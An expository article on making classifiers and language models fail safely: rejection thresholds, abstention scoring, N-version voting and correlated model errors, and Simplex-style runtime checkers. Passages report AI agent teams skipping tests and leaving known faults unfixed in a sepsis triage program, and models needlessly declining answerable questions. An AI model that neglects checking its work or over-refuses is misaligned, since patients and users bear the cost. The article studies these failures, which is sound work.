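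- a *self-checking classifier* computes its own measure of trust while it works
- a *watchdog timer* rejects answers that arrive unusually early or late
- an *input check* rejects suspicious inputs
- an *output check* rejects answers with low confidence
- a *safety wrapper* can monitor the input, the output and the classifier's internal workings

The other four combine several classifiers, each of which can reject its own answer. *Recovery blocks* run the classifiers in turn until one doesn't reject its answer. *Voting* gives an answer only if enough classifiers agree, and *weighted voting* counts some votes more heavily than others. In *stacking*, another classifier learns how to combine their answers and rejections.

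The team tested seven of the nine. They left out the watchdog because its results would depend on the computer, and the self-checking classifier because standard software doesn't provide one. In the experiments, the wrapper combined the input and output checks and rejected anything that either check rejected.

Five kinds of classifier had to distinguish normal from abnormal records in tables of network traffic, software errors and sensor readings from a metro system. Four neural networks worked on photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions.

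To simulate unknown inputs in the tables, the team removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data and kept them for the test. For example, the training data for the network classifiers contained no brute-force password attacks. These unknown records made up 20 per cent of the network test data, 12 per cent of the metro data and 8 per cent of the software-error data. For the photographs, the team rotated some images, changed their colours, added noise or generated new ones. They also made tiny changes to pixels, designed to cause as many errors as possible. These altered and generated images made up a fifth of the test images.

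| Data and classifier | Check | Errors without it | Errors delivered | Outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, random forest | Wrapper | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Metro, random forest | Wrapper | 12.6% | Under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.2% |
| Software errors, random forest | Wrapper | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52.3% |
| Network, decision tree | 0.8 threshold | 12.3% | 12.3% | None | – |
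| Network, logistic regression | 0.8 threshold | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 36.7% |

A *decision tree* classifies a record by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a *random forest* combines many such trees. Khokhar and colleagues call the network result "far from optimal" because of the correct answers it discards. The wrapper stops 98 errors but makes 223 rejections, so by Chow's reasoning it is worth using if an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a rejection. A missed break-in probably does far more harm than that. But staff have to deal with the rejected records, and a busy network could produce more than they can read.

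The metro result is almost ideal, apparently because most of the classifier's errors were unknown oil leaks and the input check caught them. These leaks made up 12 per cent of the test records, the classifier got 12.6 per cent wrong, and the wrapper rejected 12.6 per cent. On the software-error data, the input check alone also seems to have rejected mostly unknown records, but the random forest would have classified about a third of the rejected records correctly.

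The fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 had no effect on decision trees on any of the three tables. With ordinary settings, a tree keeps splitting its training data until each branch ends in examples of only one kind, so its confidence in every answer is 100 per cent. The same threshold made logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, reject more than three-fifths of the network records. A threshold of 0.8 therefore means little until somebody has calibrated the classifier.

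The image results were less encouraging. With the threshold, one network, DenseNet, gave wrong answers for 5.1 per cent of the images and right answers for 62.2 per cent, averaged over the three collections. The threshold rejected the remaining third. An input check on the same network rejected only 3.2 per cent of the images and let through wrong answers for 18.1 per cent.

Among the combined designs, voting let through the fewest errors on both tables and images, but it also rejected many right answers. Two versions of recovery blocks were tested, both starting with the classifiers that reject most. On the tables, the first version gave about as many right answers as a plain random forest and turned many errors into rejections, though fewer than voting did. The second version added a last classifier that rarely or never rejects, and on images it behaved much like a network with no rejection.

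Stacking was the only design that increased the number of right answers, and on the metro data it was nearly perfect. The final classifier learned that a record the others reject is probably abnormal. This worked because every unknown record in the experiment was an attack or a fault. On a real network, a harmless new program also produces unfamiliar traffic, and a stacked classifier could well report it as an attack. Inferring the class from a rejection doesn't work when there are more than two classes, and stacking did poorly on the photographs.

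### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can withhold an answer by saying "I don't know". The usual tests discourage this by rewarding guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025. In a 2026 paper, they examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

The paper also explains why models give so many wrong answers. A model's first stage of training teaches it to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified mathematical setting, the paper proves that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model will get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions, but this may lower its score on the benchmarks.

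Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *L* points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* points on average, and declining earns nothing. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Chow's rule applies here too. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + *L*). A penalty of *L* = 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and *L* = 9 gives 0.9.

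On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini, also from OpenAI, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it declined to answer.

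Stating the penalty for a wrong answer helped somewhat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions as the penalty rose, with one exception. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

A simple check that had a larger effect was to have each model answer twice, ask the same model whether the two answers were consistent, and withhold the answer if they were not. With no penalty stated, the check reduced GPT-5's right answers from 49 to 42 per cent and its wrong ones from about 44 to 14 per cent. Roughly four in five of the newly withheld answers were wrong, a much higher share than with the wrapper on network traffic. But the check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it misses any error that appears in both answers.

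During training, developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The risk is that models become too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models with both an instruction to abstain and a separate gate that blocks unsupported answers. The models answered when they should have declined in at most 4 per cent of cases, but two of them needlessly declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. These percentages are rough because the test had only 50 questions.

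The newest measurements come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, scores 67, although the company has since removed the easiest questions.

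Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right. Its score implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers more than half wrongly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the *hallucination rate*. The lowest rate is 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, so neither can have answered more than 4 per cent of all the questions wrongly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave a rate of 88 per cent for Google's earlier model. The questions have changed since, but that probably explains little of such a large fall.

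A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The next-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. The main score avoids this problem, but it penalises an error no more than it rewards a right answer. If each error lost nine points, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Fable 5.2 might have declined more often if the questions had stated that penalty, but Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test this before relying on it.

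### Unfamiliar inputs

Rejection matters most when an input is unlike anything in the training data, which is also when confidence scores are least reliable. If a classifier reads a snow-covered sign with a confidence of 0.97, the reading passes a threshold of 0.95. But if the classifier is right about such signs only 70 per cent of the time, and an error does 20 times as much harm as a rejection, delivering the reading does six times as much harm on average as withholding it.

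Khokhar and colleagues measured the problem by testing only on unknown inputs. The table shows the share of these inputs that each design rejected. For the single checks, the main classifier was a random forest on tabular data and DenseNet on images.

| Design | Network | Software errors | Metro | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 threshold | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
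| Input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |

One option is to check the input separately instead of relying on the classifier's confidence. The paper's tables show much better results with this approach, but the paper doesn't specify what data the input checks were trained on. If that data included examples of the supposedly unknown attacks, the checks had a much easier task than they would have in use.

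The image figures are also hard to reconcile. The input check rejected at least 83 per cent of the unknown images but only 3.2 per cent of the mixed test set, a fifth of which was unknown. If both tests used the same images, the check should have rejected at least a sixth of the mixed set. Khokhar and colleagues describe reliable confidence on unfamiliar inputs as an open problem with "suggestions but no best practices yet".

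Another approach is to train the classifier to be less confident about unfamiliar images. Tang and colleagues did this, but it helped least with photographs that resembled the training data.

Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction to cases where they know how the mix of inputs has changed. If 40 per cent of signs are snowy this winter instead of 1 per cent, developers can give more weight to the snowy images among their 999 calibration images. But only about ten of those images show snow, so ten images would carry 40 per cent of the weight. The developers also need to know the 40 per cent figure, and reweighting can't account for kinds of input that are missing from the 999 images.

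Developers can also limit the conditions in which the classifier is used. A car could stop using its sign readings whenever the temperature is below freezing and the wipers are on, whatever the confidence score. That rule would withhold many good readings, but it would work even if the classifier gave a wrong answer the highest possible confidence score. It protects only against conditions that developers have listed, so it would not withhold a misreading caused by sun glare on a warm, dry day.

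## Does running several models in parallel catch their errors?

When a classifier misreads a snowy sign with a confidence of 0.97, its output gives no indication of the mistake, but a second classifier might expose it by reading the sign differently. Engineers already compare duplicate processors this way, which works because a random hardware fault rarely affects both at once. However, two models can easily make the same mistake, because they often learn from similar data and receive the same image. The benefit of adding a second or third model therefore depends on how often the models are wrong together.

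### The arithmetic of two-out-of-three voting

Suppose three road-sign classifiers each misread 1 per cent of signs, and the car uses any answer that at least two of them give. The vote is wrong if exactly two classifiers are wrong or if all three are. If their errors are independent, so that one classifier is no more likely to be wrong when another is, the probability of a wrong vote is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

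or 0.03 per cent. Voting has reduced the error rate by a factor of more than 30.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each classifier's errors are common to all three, perhaps because none of them trained on snowy signs. The shared errors affect 0.3 per cent of signs, and voting removes none of them. If the remaining 0.7 per cent are still independent, the probability is

0.003 + 3 × 0.007² × 0.993 + 0.007³ ≈ 0.0031

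The vote is now wrong for about 0.31 per cent of signs, ten times as many as before. Adding a fourth and fifth classifier with the same weakness could not lower the error rate below 0.3 per cent. Reducing the shared portion from 30 to 10 per cent would lower it to about 0.12 per cent.

Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*, where beta is the fraction of errors that are shared. The pipeline calculation in an earlier section used a beta of 10 per cent for its two valves. The model assumes that the classifiers are equally accurate, that the voter never fails, and that a shared error always affects all three classifiers. It also assumes that any two wrong classifiers give the same wrong answer. This last assumption is pessimistic for independent errors, because the wrong answers may differ. If the three answers are 30, 50 and 80, there is no majority and the car can reject the reading.

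### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed applying the same idea to software faults. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

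Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight versions failed together.

Some pairs failed together much more often than that average suggests. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed in 323 cases, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, also failed in all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

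Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. The program had to detect when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

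### Why separate teams fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

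P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, the probability that they fail together would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent, even though the teams never influenced each other.

The sign classifier shows how large the effect can be. It misreads 2 per cent of clean signs and 30 per cent of snowy ones, which gives an error rate of 13.2 per cent in a winter when 40 per cent of signs are snowy. Suppose a second team trains a classifier with the same error rates, and the two classifiers' errors are independent on clean signs and also on snowy ones. Squaring 13.2 per cent suggests that both will be wrong for 1.7 per cent of signs. The true figure is more than twice as high:

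0.6 × 0.02² + 0.4 × 0.3² ≈ 3.6%

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. If the two methods have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance can also be negative, and then the pair does better than independent versions would. Suppose the second team trains mainly on winter photographs, and its classifier misreads 10 per cent of clean signs but only 4 per cent of snowy ones. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.0 per cent of signs, but the actual figure is 0.6 per cent. The second classifier is useful because it does worst on different kinds of signs from the first. Putting the teams in separate offices or forbidding them to talk would not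 guarantee that.

### Is it still worth paying for several versions?

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had already addressed several likely objections. One was that students are not professional programmers, but the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. Another was that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson argued that few projects could afford to duplicate a large system, so designers would probably duplicate only small, critical parts.

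They showed that engineers calculating reliability could not assume that program versions fail independently. They also cautioned that their result came from one application and did not prove that N-version programming never works.

Les Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asked whether several ordinary versions of a program are better than one very good one. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting, but extra testing and care do not remove every bug from a single version either. Hatton concluded that using diverse versions was "significantly superior" to the state of the art in single versions, and cost-effective in the long run, particularly where failures are expensive.

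The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that using several versions brings some improvement but argues that other kinds of fault tolerance are better value. It cites an analysis by Lui Sha, who assumed a fixed budget and almost always preferred to spend it on one reliable version.

Experiments support Hatton's basic claim that diversity helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found that diverse software was more reliable than a single version "on average". But a regulator has to judge a particular system, which may be better or worse than the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, emphasise how hard it is to measure the dependence between a system's versions. An engineer with two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands can't simply multiply the figures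 and claim that both will fail together only once in a million.

### Versions written by AI

Coding agents have weakened the objection about cost, because they can write another version in minutes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models, each writing the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test, and 27 of those then ran a million more cases without failing. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

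One geometrical mistake caused most of the overlap. The program must determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the triangle they form has an angle wider than 90 degrees. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

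Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very poor version raised the first average sharply. It accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and two better versions could easily outvote it. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 with voting.

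Voting also tended to help a group either completely or very little. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single versions, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each. If two of the three versions contained the circle mistake, they outvoted the third even when it was right.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, the team found that a single program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90 per cent, and voting among five to 91 per cent. That was less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.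 The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup would have been most useful.

No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair reached 97 per cent, while one of the two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reached 98 per cent by itself. For these models, one good version beats several, which is the opposite of what Hatton found.

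### Language models that share mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

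In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities.

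These percentages indicate how often two wrong models would form a false majority instead of splitting their votes. They are not the beta in the voting calculation, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at the link with accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the team needed a score that removes this effect. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. With independent errors they would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, which makes 82 per cent in all. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, the pair has covered half of the distance between chance and perfect overlap:

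(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues' own score also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and the probability it gave each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

The trend may not hold for every kind of task. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. Multiple-choice questions may also increase agreement because every model sees the same plausible wrong option.

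Newer measurements mostly confirm that the overlap is large:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. Shared errors are one reason, and weak models outvoting a strong one may be another.
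- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models to judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

The title of the last paper comes from a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is *r*, the number is

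*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The average correlation between models can hide how often they all fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. No vote can select a right answer that none of the models gave, so the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits the accuracy of any voting scheme. Only 17 problems fell into this group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5.2 per cent estimate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A computer graded the answers against a key, so a few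 of the 17 may reflect an error in the key or a right answer in an unexpected format.

### Which differences help?

Several of these studies compared models or programs that had something in common with ones that did not.

| What differs | Measure | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Share of the ideal gain from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | Share of the ideal gain from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.44 |
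| Model | Share of the ideal gain from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Model family | Correlation of errors on mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The "ideal gain" is the improvement that three versions would bring if their failures were independent. Using different models achieves much more of this gain than rewording the prompt, but still less than half. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

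All of these comparisons gave the models the same questions, so they can't show how much a different source of information would help. If snow hides the number on a sign, every classifier that receives the photograph lacks that information, but a stored map could still supply it. Nuclear plants apply this principle to their protection systems. These systems commonly have parallel channels that each read the plant's data separately, and any channel can trigger a shutdown, according to Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*.

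A cheaper option is to vary the input from one sensor. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao, 2026) combines detections from several models or several camera frames in a driving simulator, and proposes measuring how well the versions cover one another's errors before choosing a combination. Measuring this is closer to Littlewood and Miller's advice than choosing models by brand. However, if snow obscures a sign in one frame, it will usually obscure it in the next frames too.

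Developers can also vary the task. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect the contradiction without checking the arithmetic. Depending on the data set, this method caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers did not contradict each other.

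### Voting to continue, comparing to stop

A voter hides an error and lets the system carry on, but a comparison can stop the system whenever two outputs differ, which turns a silent failure into a signalled one. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish State Railways in the Gothenburg area, the signals turned red if two programs controlling them disagreed. Both systems could stop because the aircraft could land without those controls and the trains could wait.

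The table applies the earlier assumptions to the sign classifiers. Each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and its errors are either all independent or 30 per cent shared.

| Arrangement | Silent errors, independent | Readings withheld, independent | Silent errors, 30% shared | Readings withheld, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | None | 1% | None |
| Three, majority vote | 0.03% | None | 0.31% | None |
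| Two that must agree | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.30% | 1.4% |
| Three that must agree | 0.0001% | 3.0% | 0.30% | 2.1% |

If errors are independent, requiring three classifiers to agree is about 300 times better at preventing silent errors than taking a majority vote. If the classifiers share errors, that advantage almost disappears, but the system still withholds 2.1 per cent of its readings. Requiring two classifiers to agree is then about as safe as requiring three, and it withholds fewer readings.

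A majority vote suits a function that has to keep running, such as steering. But it treats all misreadings alike, even though mistaking a speed limit of 30 for 80 is more dangerous than mistaking 80 for 30. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) therefore weights the votes of three sign-reading models according to a measure of safety.

For a comparison, the important figure is the share of one model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. Gorbett and colleagues calculate it from the models' error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

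P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

When two models judge true-or-false claims, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so comparing them exposes an error only if one of them is right. If the models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of claims, and the weaker model exposes 90 per cent of the better one's errors. That share falls to about 56 per cent if the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and to 43 per cent if it is 0.36.

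Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8, even though their correlation was lower. With another way of training the classifiers, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. The models' own error rates mattered about as much as the correlation and varied a great deal between pairs, so adding a less similar model helps little if it is also less accurate.

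Comparing a model's answers with each other is easier because it needs no second model. The two-answer check in the previous section did this and removed many of GPT-5's wrong answers. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly. It compared 50 answers per question in tests of science and mathematics, and the rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the check finds no disagreement and does not stop the system.

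### Teams of agents that check less

Teams of AI agents often divide the work, leaving no agent responsible for checking the whole. A team may therefore be less redundant than it looks, even though any member could notice another's mistake. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

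One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to give up.

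The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they discovered it. Across all five models, single agents outperformed teams by an average of 24 points, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. They call the pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders who each leave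 it to someone else to help.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that read the transcripts knew how each program had performed, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second job, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points. But the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which came from Anthropic.

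Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and for one programmer, the safety lead, to be responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, the written requirements alone did not make the agents test more, but appointing a safety lead did.

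## Can a simpler checker keep a model's errors from causing harm?

The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran on the same model as the other agents, so it could easily share their mistakes. Safety engineers often pair a complex component with a far simpler checker that works differently and overrules the component if the result would be dangerous. This can work because many tasks are much harder to do than to check. Driving through a city takes a very large model, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check whether a car could still stop before it reaches the lorry ahead.

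### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, for control systems. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast program safely:

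1. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any.
2. When the fast program finishes, a checker reads through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead.

This is a recovery block with a better test. The output "2, 2, 2", which passed the simple acceptance test described earlier, can't occur here because the fast program can't change a number. Sha points out that the final list is right even if a person does the fast sorting.

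Physical machines need a different test, because often nobody can say which steering command is correct. A Simplex checker works out whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. The checker allows any command that passes this test, even a clumsy or wasteful one. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the backup takes over.

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

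The untrusted component can also be a person. After surgery, some patients can press a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, but a pump that limits the total dose is safe however often the patient presses the button.

Sha requires all such designs to prevent faults in the complex component from corrupting the simple one or the software that connects them. The simple component must also run on time and work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. A checker that shares a processor with the model and freezes when the model uses up the memory fails these conditions, even if its calculations are correct.

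Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term *doer/checker* for a closely related design. The doer produces commands, and the checker shuts both down if a command fails its test. Developers can then build the doer to a lower integrity level and concentrate their effort on the checker. A car that must keep steering after a shutdown needs another pair, or a simpler backup, to bring it to a stop.

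### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators normally expect developers to show that software is safe before it flies, an approach engineers call *design-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, describes *run-time assurance* as an alternative or addition. With run-time assurance, a drone may contain a component that lacks the usual safety evidence, such as a neural network or a part from the car industry, if verified components limit what that component can do.

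The standard also lets developers upgrade the untrusted component after certification with few changes to the approval. Retraining the model doesn't invalidate a safety argument that depends on the checker.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, applies the standard's earlier edition to learned components. The engineers accept that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, and they aim to keep that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety.

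### A braking envelope, step by step

Suppose a learned model drives a car, and engineers add a checker to keep the car from hitting anything in its lane. The table shows what each part of the ASTM standard corresponds to in this car.

| Part | Job in the car |
|---|---|
| Complex function | The learned model steers, accelerates and brakes |
| Input manager | Confirms that the sensor readings are consistent with one another |
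| Safety monitor | Compares the gap ahead with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Disconnects the model from the accelerator and brakes |
| Recovery function | Brakes hard until the car stops |

The checker monitors the gap to the nearest obstacle, measured by a radar that the model doesn't control. The input manager can test the radar against the speedometer. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the gap to a parked lorry should shrink by one metre every 0.05 seconds. If it doesn't, one of the readings is probably wrong.

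Next comes the time budget. The radar reading may be 0.1 seconds old, and the next check may be 0.05 seconds away. The switch takes another 0.05 seconds and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, which makes *T* = 0.5 seconds in all. The engineers have to assume that the model does the worst thing possible in that time, which is to accelerate. If the car can accelerate at *a* and brake at *b*, and *m* is a margin for measurement error, the car needs a gap of at least

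*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b* + *m*

With *v* = 20 m/s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *m* = 3 metres, the car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs 36.75 metres to stop. With the margin, the total is 50 metres.

If the model fails to notice a parked lorry, the car keeps going until the gap falls to 50 metres. The monitor then triggers the switch, and the car brakes and stops short of the lorry. The monitor would respond the same way whether the model's mistake came from a misread image, a programming bug or a flipped bit.

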